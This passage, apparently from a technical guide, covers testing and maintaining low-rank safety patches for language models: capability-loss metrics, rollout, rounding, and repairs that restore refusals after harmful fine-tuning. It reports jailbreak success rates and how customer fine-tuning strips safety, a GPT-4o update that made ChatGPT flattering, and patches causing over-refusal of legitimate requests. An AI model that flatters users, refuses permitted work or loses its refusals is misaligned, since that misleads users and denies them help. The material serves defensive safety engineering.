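| Phi-4-mini | 64.8 | −3.0 | −10.6 | −12.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 52.3 | −2.6 | −11.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 36.0 | −2.2 | −4.9 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.1 | −0.7 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Average | | −3.4 | −12.9 | −6.2 |

The average MMLU loss of 3.4 points would be within a five-point limit, but Llama lost 8.4. Which model lost the most also depends on the test, since Phi had the largest loss on instruction-following. A report should give the worst result for each ability alongside the average, and an operator deploying Llama should ignore the average.

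The first MMLU measure used the probabilities of the answer letters. For the known questions, the model generated its answers with some randomness, and the measure included only questions that the original model had answered correctly. This measure is harsher because it can't show any gains from the edit. The known questions were also drawn from a sample of just 200. Still, changing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size lowered this measure by only 3.4 points, so most of the 12.9-point loss comes from the edit itself.

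Choosing the edit's strength by honesty alone made the damage worse. The researchers first considered strengths down to $\alpha=-1$, then extended the range to −1.25. The stronger settings added less than one point of honesty on each of two benchmarks, but the average loss on known questions grew from 8.1 to 12.9 points. Limiting the MMLU loss as well would probably have been worth the small loss of honesty. With limits of five and two points, the method still beat the alternatives on average.

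General benchmarks would not have detected another side effect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues asked the models for 150 legitimate falsehoods, such as the mistaken belief of a character in a story. Llama complied 29 percentage points less often after the edit. In role-play, its compliance fell from 98% to 54%, mostly because it corrected the false claim instead of staying in character. The team should therefore add tests of harmless behaviour that uses the same ability as the harmful behaviour.

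### Counting changed answers

Some measures don't require an answer key, so a team can apply them to its own users' prompts. The simplest is the share of answers that change. In the opening example, the total number of correct answers changed by only 10 out of 1,000, but the edit changed whether 60 of the 1,000 answers were right.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes "flips". In its tests, compression changed up to 13.6% of answers, while accuracy usually moved by no more than two percentage points. The paper's flip count includes only changes between right and wrong, so it requires an answer key. Counting every changed answer removes that requirement, and raised the totals by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

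Gains and losses often nearly cancel because wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. The margin between a model's chosen answer and the runner-up is usually smaller when the chosen answer is wrong. When Dutta and colleagues used one method to compress Llama-2-70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Compressed models with more flips also did worse in MT-Bench conversations, so flips can be a sign of damage that doesn't show up in accuracy.

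Some of a model's answers change between runs even when its weights have not been edited. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of answers flipped when they reran the same model, and up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or software that ran it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes subtracting this background rate and reporting only the excess. A team can measure the rate to subtract by running the original model twice.

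Flip rates alone don't establish harm. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but accuracy was unchanged in the first and fell by 0.79 points in the second.

### Measuring divergence between output distributions

A model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. To detect this, the team lets the original model answer a few thousand ordinary prompts, feeds those answers to both models, and compares their next-token probabilities at every position. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the original and edited distributions at position $t$, two common measures are

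$$\text{KL}=\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},\qquad \text{TV}=\frac1T\sum_t\frac12\sum_v|p_t(v)-q_t(v)|$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. TV is the total variation, the amount of probability that the edit moves from some tokens to others. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the edit changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1 and the most likely token changes. If the edit instead changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total variation is also 0.1, but the most likely token stays the same.

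Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared these measures on 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.03 suggests that about 3% of top tokens changed. KL was harder to interpret. When the results came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changed top tokens in 11% of comparisons, compared with 1% for total variation. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns against assuming the same ratio holds for them.

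Neither measure distinguishes improvement from damage. At the same KL and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, one way of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B cost 33.3 points of accuracy while another gained 4.8. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain this with a simple identity:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

$V$ is the number of flips and $f$ is the share that are improvements. In the opening example, $V$ is 60 and $f$ is 25/60, which gives the one-point drop. KL mainly predicts $V$. Across 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72), but the correlation was zero among the 17 versions closest to the original. Most safety patches that a team would consider releasing should also be close to the original, so a low KL can't replace the capability tests.

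The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed too. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL measured on a new task predicted forgetting on other tasks. The KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation rests on only six results.

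For a safety edit, the KL on the new task is especially hard to interpret, because replacing poisoning instructions with a refusal produces a large divergence even if the edit changes nothing else. It makes more sense to measure KL on the behaviour that should stay the same. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL on an earlier task, measured on text the old model wrote, puts an upper bound on the expected loss of performance on that task.

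Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide a change in the first token, which often determines whether the model refuses. A divergence of 2 at the first token of a 200-token answer adds only 0.01 to the average. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, accuracy held up whenever the average stayed below 0.01, but those models had been quantized, which disturbs the whole model, rather than trained to refuse. The team should report the first token's divergence separately and examine the prompts with the largest divergence.

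KL divergence can never be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that low-precision calculations can produce negative values, and that the official calculation was least reliable for the models closest to the original. A small patch leaves the model close to the original, so computing the probabilities in 32-bit precision or higher is a sensible precaution.

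### Perplexity and hidden states

Perplexity is cheap to compute but easy to misread. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_t\log q_t(x_t)\right)$$

An edit can leave perplexity unchanged because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2. If an edit changes these to 0.25 and 1, the perplexity is still 2, although both predictions have changed. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about random noise in a model's log-probabilities, which can make its writing worse without changing perplexity. A sharp rise in perplexity is a good reason to reject an edit, but the damage to Llama's knowledge occurred while perplexity was within the allowed range.

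Let $h$ and $h'$ be the hidden states (the model's internal vectors) at the same token and layer before and after the edit. The relative shift is $\|h'-h\|/\|h\|$. The team can average this over each group of prompts and plot it by layer to see where the edit starts to affect the model and whether the effect fades or grows in later layers. A large shift on harmless prompts is a warning, but there is no accepted threshold because the change may not affect what later layers compute. The most useful comparison is between groups of prompts, such as the harmless prompts and jailbreaks that Mou and colleagues compared.

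### Comparing internal features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines model diffing as identifying differences in the two models' features or circuits, including changes in how the models use shared ones. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as medical dosage.

One common tool is the crosscoder, a small network that learns a single set of features for both the original and edited models. It takes the two models' activations for the same text, joined into one vector, and reconstructs them from a few active features at a time. Features that contribute to only one model's activations are candidates for something the edit added or removed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained on 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison, either between two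 8-billion-parameter models or between an 8-billion- and a 20-billion-parameter model. The researchers then strengthened or weakened candidate features to check whether they affected behaviour.

Small edits are harder to diff than whole models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a version designed to find them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests learning features from the difference between the two models' activations instead, because the purpose of searching for hidden behaviour is to find what changed. It is also hard to attribute a feature to the edit, since a feature found in the edited model may reflect the text used to learn the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a remedy that starts with features learned from the original model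 and introduces the new text and the edited model in separate stages.

A low-rank edit allows a simpler check, because the team already knows $\Delta W$. For a rank-1 edit, the dot product of its row vector and the layer's input gives the edit's strength at each token. The team can run a large sample of ordinary text through the model and read the passages where the edit acts most strongly. If the pharmacology patch acts strongly on school chemistry worksheets, the team can test school chemistry next. Like the damage formula for computed edits, this check doesn't account for how later layers respond.

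Neither kind of diffing can establish that an ability survived. Its main value is in suggesting tests that nobody had thought to write.

### A loss budget for repeated edits

If the team compares each release only with the one before it, small losses can add up. When a test allows a one-point drop per release, 12 releases can all pass and still lose 12 points in total. The team should therefore keep an unchanged copy of the original model and compare each new version with both the original and its predecessor.

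Suppose each release lowers true accuracy by 0.3 points and flips 3% of answers between right and wrong. On 4,000 questions, the standard error of a comparison with the previous release is 0.27 points, so each loss looks like noise. After 12 releases, the model has lost 3.6 points. Now suppose the team also allows a total loss of at most three points from the original model. If 12% of answers have flipped relative to the original, the standard error is 0.55 points, and the lower confidence limit is 0.9 points below the measured change. A release can therefore pass only if its measured loss is at most 2.1 points. The model reaches that loss at the seventh release, so the eighth would fail.

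Comparing each release with its predecessor is still useful because fewer answers differ, which makes a sudden drop easier to detect and trace to one release. The budget should limit losses in measured abilities rather than changes in weight norms. Each important ability needs its own budget, because otherwise a gain in mathematics could offset a loss in tool use.

The team also needs to rerun the original model whenever the software changes. Kübler and colleagues saw a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fall from 57.2% to 17.7%, but the drop was much smaller in different software, which pointed to a bug. If they hadn't compared the two, they might have blamed the compression.

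### Many tests and one benchmark

If the team releases an edit only when it passes all eight ability tests, the chance of approving one that exceeds any margin is still at most 5%, so the individual tests need no stricter limits. But this rule can also reject good edits. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all eight only 17% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all eight to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions per test.

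If the team instead wants to report which individual abilities survived, it has eight chances to make a false claim. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of claims keeps the overall risk below 5%. *PRISM* did this by using a 1% error rate for each of its five comparisons.

Searching for damage needs other methods. Kübler and colleagues propose three:

- The pooled test adds up losses and gains across all the benchmarks. It works best when the damage is widespread.
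- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and simulates how strong the worst result would look by chance. It is best at finding damage to a single ability.
- Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values into $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$, which is large when several of them are small. It is a compromise between the other two.

On an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test was not significant ($p=0.21$). But the max-drop test gave $p=0.014$, which suggests that the damage was concentrated in one benchmark. If any of the three tests can raise an alarm at $p<0.05$, the false alarm rate can be as high as 15%, which is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a closer look.

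Choosing between edits on one benchmark inflates the winner's score, just as choosing between checkpoints does. If a team tries 20 equally good patches on 1,000 questions, each with an independent standard error of 0.77 points, the top-scoring patch will look about 1.4 points better than it is. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had a related problem with a second edit, which reduced sexist answers. They chose its settings partly by checking that the models still followed harmless style instructions, such as writing in rhyme. But on new test prompts, Llama's rate of following such instructions fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, and Qwen's fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. Each test had only 24 prompts, so chance may account for part of the difference.

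Like the safety tests, a capability benchmark becomes less reliable over repeated releases, because developers learn which changes raise its score. The final comparison therefore needs questions that haven't influenced the patch. Whenever the team replaces those questions, it also has to run the frozen original model on the new ones.

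## Releasing, maintaining and withdrawing edits

A patch that passes every test can still fail after release, because the file the server loads may differ from the one the team tested. Merging, rounding and quantisation all change the weights, and later changes to the model can weaken the patch.

### Releasing a patch

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose a cycle for updating what deployed models know. It consists of admission thresholds, a gradual rollout, monitoring, a way to reverse the change and an audit record. This is a proposal, not an account of what developers do, but it suits safety patches. For the pharmacology-exam patch, the steps could be:

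1. Store the unedited weights where no release can overwrite them, along with a checksum, a short code that reveals any change to the file.
2. Build the exact file that the server will load, including any merging, rounding or quantisation.
3. Run the safety and capability tests on that file, using the serving software.
4. Give the new version to a small share of users, and compare them with an equally large group on the old version.
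5. Widen the release in stages, keeping the old version ready to load.

For each version, the team should log the checksums of the base model and patch, the version of the training data, the random seed and settings, the merging order and precision, the software version and the test results. It should also log which version produced each answer. Assigning versions by user instead of by request prevents a conversation from switching models halfway through.

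A small release is more useful for detecting over-refusal than for showing that the patch stops attacks. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which one in 50 is harmless but resembles a harmful request, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A 1% release receives 200 of the harmless lookalikes and 10 harmful requests a day. If the patch raises over-refusal on the lookalikes from 5% to 8%, the team would see about 16 mistaken refusals on the first day, compared with 10 in a comparison group of the same size. That difference could easily be chance. After ten days the counts would be about 160 and 100, which is hard to explain by chance. Ten harmful requests a day are too few to measure how well the patch stops attacks, so the team has to measure that before the release.

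### Separate files, merging and rounding

A separate adapter is easy to withdraw, but a configuration error can leave it off without anyone noticing. The server should check the adapter's checksum and run a few known test prompts whenever it starts. Merging the patch into the model's weights avoids this problem, but rounding can erase part of the patch.

Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a patch changes such a weight by less than half that gap, about 0.00006, rounding restores the old value.

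Safety patches can easily be this small. A patch with a Frobenius norm of 0.5 to one of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward matrices changes a typical entry by about 0.000065. If the changes are normally distributed, about two thirds of those to weights near 0.02 would round to zero and nearly all the rest to ±0.00012. Smaller weights lose less of the patch because the values that can be stored are closer together, with a gap of only 0.000015 near 0.002.

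Merging patches one at a time loses more of the edits to rounding. Suppose five patches each add 0.00005 to a weight near 0.02. If the team rounds after each merge, all five changes vanish. If it adds them before rounding, the weight changes by about 0.00024, close to the intended 0.00025. So the team should add all the patches to the unedited weights in 32-bit precision and round once. Keeping the patch separate from the original weights avoids most of the rounding loss, because the server never rounds their sum.

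### After quantisation

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. If a 4-bit format spreads 16 levels evenly between −0.06 and 0.06, the levels are 0.008 apart, more than 100 times the typical change in the example. The patch still has some effect, because the weights lie at many different points between levels before quantisation. It pushes about one weight in 120 over a rounding boundary to the next level, changing that weight by 0.008. Averaged over many weights, the change is about the right size but very noisy.

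Direct evidence on quantised safety patches is scarce. *TRACE*, for example, reports no tests of them. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, compression mostly changed answers with narrow margins, so a refusal that is only slightly more likely than a harmful answer is probably at risk. The team can quantise the base model and keep the patch as a separate 16-bit adapter, but the patch will then act on weights other than those it was trained on. Either way, the quantised model needs its own safety tests.

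### Removing the third of five patches

The team can withdraw the newest patch by reloading the previous release. Removing an older patch is harder because later ones may depend on it.

Suppose the team trained five patches in order, each with the earlier ones in place. Patch 3 stops the pharmacology-exam jailbreak, patch 4 stops the veterinary-dosing-chart jailbreak, and patch 5 corrects the over-refusal that patch 3 caused. The numbers below show how strongly each patch pushes the model towards refusal. For simplicity, the pushes add up, and the model refuses when their total exceeds 0.5.

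| Prompt | Patches 1 and 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | All five | Without patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology exam | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Veterinary chart | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Student's harmless question | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Removing patch 3 reopens the pharmacology jailbreak, as expected. It also reopens the veterinary one, even with patch 4 in place, because patch 4 added only the change that patch 3 had not already made. Patch 5 now corrects a fault that no longer exists, which could make the model answer harmful questions that resemble the student's question.

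The team should retrain patches 4 and 5 without patch 3 and repeat all the safety tests. Which version to serve in the meantime depends on why patch 3 is being withdrawn. If it makes the assistant refuse too many students, leaving it in for a few days is probably better than reopening two jailbreaks. If it breaks the assistant's tools, the team could go back to the release that has only patches 1 and 2 and use an output filter against the later attacks.

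If the patches are merged, subtracting patch 3 also leaves rounding errors. Subtracting a single small patch and rounding again usually returns each weight to its old value. This can fail if the patch moved a weight into a range where storable values are further apart, or if the team merged other patches too. Suppose the five patches add 0.00019 in total to a weight near 0.02, including 0.00005 from patch 3. The merged file stores the total as 0.00024. Subtracting 0.00005 leaves 0.00019, which rounds back to 0.00024, so the subtraction has no effect. The correct result is the sum of the other four patches, 0.00014, which rounds to 0.00012. To get it, the team should rebuild the file from the unedited weights and the patches it wants to keep.

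In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that, by the company's account, had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and quicker to agree with users. OpenAI has not described the update as a low-rank edit. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then restored the previous version over about a day. The update had looked good in offline tests and small-scale user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. A gradual rollout can miss a fault that nobody measures, so the old version needs to stay available after the rollout is complete.

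### Harmless factual edits can weaken refusals

Later changes unrelated to safety can also stop a patch from working. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from DELMAN's developers, edited false but harmless facts from CounterFact into Llama-3-8B and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to malicious questions (the attack success rate). The rate for the unedited model was 12.3%.

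| Factual edits | AlphaEdit (%) | MEMIT (%) | SAME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 21.0 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 12.6 |

With AlphaEdit, attack success rose to 21.0% after 2,000 edits, then fell to 17.9% after 2,500. Wang and colleagues suggest the model may have become less capable in general, so the fall is not necessarily a recovery. They report no error bars, and MEMIT's rise is small enough that it could be partly noise. These tests measured the model's original safety training, but a safety patch could erode in the same way.

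SAME, their remedy, changes AlphaEdit in two ways. It adds the activations from harmful questions that the model already refuses to the set that the null-space projection protects. It also steers each edit in a safety direction. To find this direction, the researchers run harmful questions through the model twice, once with an instruction to refuse and once with an instruction to answer. They then fit a linear map $T$ from the activations for answering to those for refusing. At an activation $h$, the safety direction is

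$$d = \frac{T(h)-h}{\|T(h)-h\|}$$

SAME favours this direction when it searches for each new value. In the last edited layer, it also adds $\frac{\beta}{2}d$ to each residual before solving for the weight change, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The published formula for $T$ has the two sets of activations swapped, so anyone reimplementing the method should fit $T$ independently.

Protecting refusals seems to account for much of the benefit. In a harder test on the same model, a fifth of the edits taught it to comply with harmful requests. Attack success was 54.1% with AlphaEdit, 42.0% with SAME without the safety direction, and 31.7% with full SAME. These results support including existing refusals in the retain set.

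The safety direction pushes even harmless facts slightly towards refusal, which may be a drawback. On Qwen3-4B, attack success fell to 5.8% after 3,500 harmless edits with SAME, below the unedited model's 9.7%. That could be a real safety gain or a growing tendency to refuse, and Wang and colleagues report no over-refusal test that would distinguish the two.

### Successive fine-tuning for new domains

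Fine-tuning a model for new subjects can do more damage. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. After each subject they measured a composite safety score, the average of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias:

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
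| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The composite score doesn't show which behaviour changed. Ordinary LoRA lost 47.8 points over three subjects, or 143 points across the three component scores. Refusal alone can lose at most 100, so truthfulness or bias must have worsened too. The starting score is also possible only if the model scored at least 74% on the truthfulness test, which is surprisingly high for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

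SafeAnchor works like OGPSA in reverse, protecting safety while the model learns a task. For each of 500 safety examples, which include refusals and helpful answers, it computes the gradient $g$ of the correct answer's log-probability, then averages the matrices $gg^\top$. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions in which small changes to the adapter affect those answers most. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total. The method removes most of the task gradient along these directions and penalises changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and briefly trains on safety examples again if refusals have fallen by more than 5%.

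Most of the safety gain came from the projection. A strict version raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered average task performance from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing it in less sensitive layers and adding the other parts brought safety to 85.2 and task performance to 61.4. Safety fell to 80.1 when the directions were not recomputed after each subject. Even with full protection, the model lost about two points per subject, so a team would still have to repair or retrain it eventually.

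None of these methods can stop someone who holds the weights from removing a patch.

### Four repairs for fine-tuned models

An operator that fine-tunes models for customers may need to restore safety afterwards without losing what each customer's model learned. The following methods are designed to do this with small changes to the weights.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early and influential repair that needs no training. For each layer, the repair subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained chat model to get $V$. It then uses $V$ to project the customer's update $\Delta W$ onto directions associated with safety training, but only in layers where the projection would change the update's direction a lot. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned to summarise dialogues with data that included harmful examples, the repair cut attack success from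 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summarisation score by less than a point.

The theory is weak, however. The exact projection is $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. If $V$ is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix, so projecting changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues instead use the faster $VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, which isn't a projection and can shrink the update to almost nothing. If $V$ has a norm of 5 spread evenly over 4,096 directions, for example, this matrix multiplies the update by about 0.001. Much of the repair may therefore come from nearly deleting the customer's update in the selected layers. This would explain why applying the method to every layer after training on purely harmful data returned attack success to exactly the original 3.03%.

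Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, add a safety edit to the customer's model and leave the customer's update in place. They deliberately train an unsafe copy of the model and subtract its weights from the original's to get a safety vector. This vector contains unrelated changes too, so they filter it. They record each layer's outputs on 128 harmful requests, find the leading output directions $U$, and add a multiple of $UU^\top\delta$, where $\delta$ is that layer's part of the safety vector. A measure based on entropy sets how many directions each layer keeps. (The actual method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.)

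The filter limits the damage to the customer's task. On Llama-3.1-8B trained to classify news, the unfiltered vector lowered accuracy from 86% to 69%, while the filtered one lowered it only to 85%. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 4% to 100% with the filtered vector but only to 51% with the unfiltered one. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model to resist jailbreaks, which cut its IFEval score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the filtered part of that change to the original model gave the same safety scores and an IFEval score of 81.9. A team with a patch that improves safety but damages other abilities could try the same filter.

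In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the customer's model for ten epochs on a single example, in which the model refuses a request to bypass security checks. On models that had already undergone harmful training, this cut attack success from 95.5% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B, whose rate before the harmful training was 23.6%. Task scores hardly changed. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

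Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the low rank of safety gradients. But any short example gives a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject, because a weight matrix's gradient on one example is a sum of one column-times-row product per token. Their better evidence is that their example's leading gradient directions overlap heavily with those of the whole safety set (0.88 out of 1 on Llama-3.1-8B).

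*TRACE* prepares one rank-64 LoRA patch per base model and adds it unchanged to every customer's model. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the model on harmful and ordinary data with the patch switched off, as might happen to a customer's model. The second freezes those weights and trains the patch on refusals and ordinary data. The patch therefore learns to restore safety at many stages of damage.

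The customers' data in these results mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task. Each row comes from the method's own researchers, who used different safety tests:

| Method | Model and task | Unsafe answers, before and after (%) | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B, summaries | 45.5 → 8.8 | 50.7 → 49.8 |
| LSSF | Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 96 → 0 | 86 → 85 |
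| One example | Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 96.7 → 0 | 97.3 → 97.1 |
| TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 80 → 2 | 76 → 77 |

All four look excellent here, but two of them did much worse when *TRACE* tested them on Llama-3.1-8B after full fine-tuning on three purely harmful datasets. These are the shares of harmful requests that received safe answers, with the time each repair took per customer:

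| Repair | 100 examples (%) | 500 examples (%) | 1,000 examples (%) | Seconds per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Safe LoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 123 |
| One example | 100 | 67 | 13 | 15 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |

Researchers rarely tune rival methods as carefully as their own. For purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to every layer, whereas *TRACE* used a fixed threshold for all customers. The fixed threshold is more realistic, since an operator can't know in advance which customers are malicious. It is less clear why repair from one example failed, because Zhang and colleagues found that it worked even after training on 1,000 harmful examples.

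The competing methods sometimes also reduced performance on the customer's task. In *TRACE*'s tests, repair from one example lowered a harmless customer's score on database queries from 81% to 19%, and Safe LoRA lowered a summarisation score from 47% to 8%. TRACE's patch changed no task score by more than 1.7 points and required about 21 minutes of one-time preparation.

*TRACE* also found that a patch trained only on the undamaged base model raised safe answers from 10% to just 16%. An ordinary safety patch may therefore give little protection once a customer has fine-tuned the model on harmful data. An operator that offers fine-tuning should also train its patches on damaged copies and test the patches on customers' models.

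I would start with TRACE's approach, but its tests leave out borderline requests. The patch was trained to give a single refusal sentence, and the customers' tasks were nothing like harmful requests. A pharmacology company's fine-tuned assistant would be a much harder test. The published experiments also cover only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

### What developers are known to do

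There is no public evidence that any major developer ships safety updates as low-rank edits. Company researchers study these edits, including one at IBM who co-wrote *Safe LoRA* and others at Ant Group who worked on *LSSF* and *TRACE*, but none of these papers reports a release to users. Developers rarely publish how they change a model's weights between versions, so some may use such edits privately. A team adopting them can't rely on an established record of long-term use and has to build its own.

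### When to retrain

At some point it becomes safer to retrain on the accumulated data than to add another patch. No study has established exact thresholds, but these are good reasons to retrain:

- The model already has one or two temporary patches and needs another.
- A new patch reopens an old jailbreak, and fixing that one reopens something else.
- The next release would probably exceed the total capability loss that the team agreed to accept.
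- Over-refusal on the same test prompts has risen for several releases in a row.
- Withdrawing one patch would mean retraining several others.
- New failures no longer share a trick. If the model falls for exams, dosing charts and cooking recipes alike, it probably fails to recognise the danger itself.
- The base model or its quantisation is about to change, so every patch needs new tests anyway.

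The team should start from the unedited weights, leave out data from withdrawn patches and include the harmless requests that earlier patches wrongly refused. If a single patch trained on the combined data still fails, a low-rank edit probably can't hold all the fixes, and the data should go into the next full training run.
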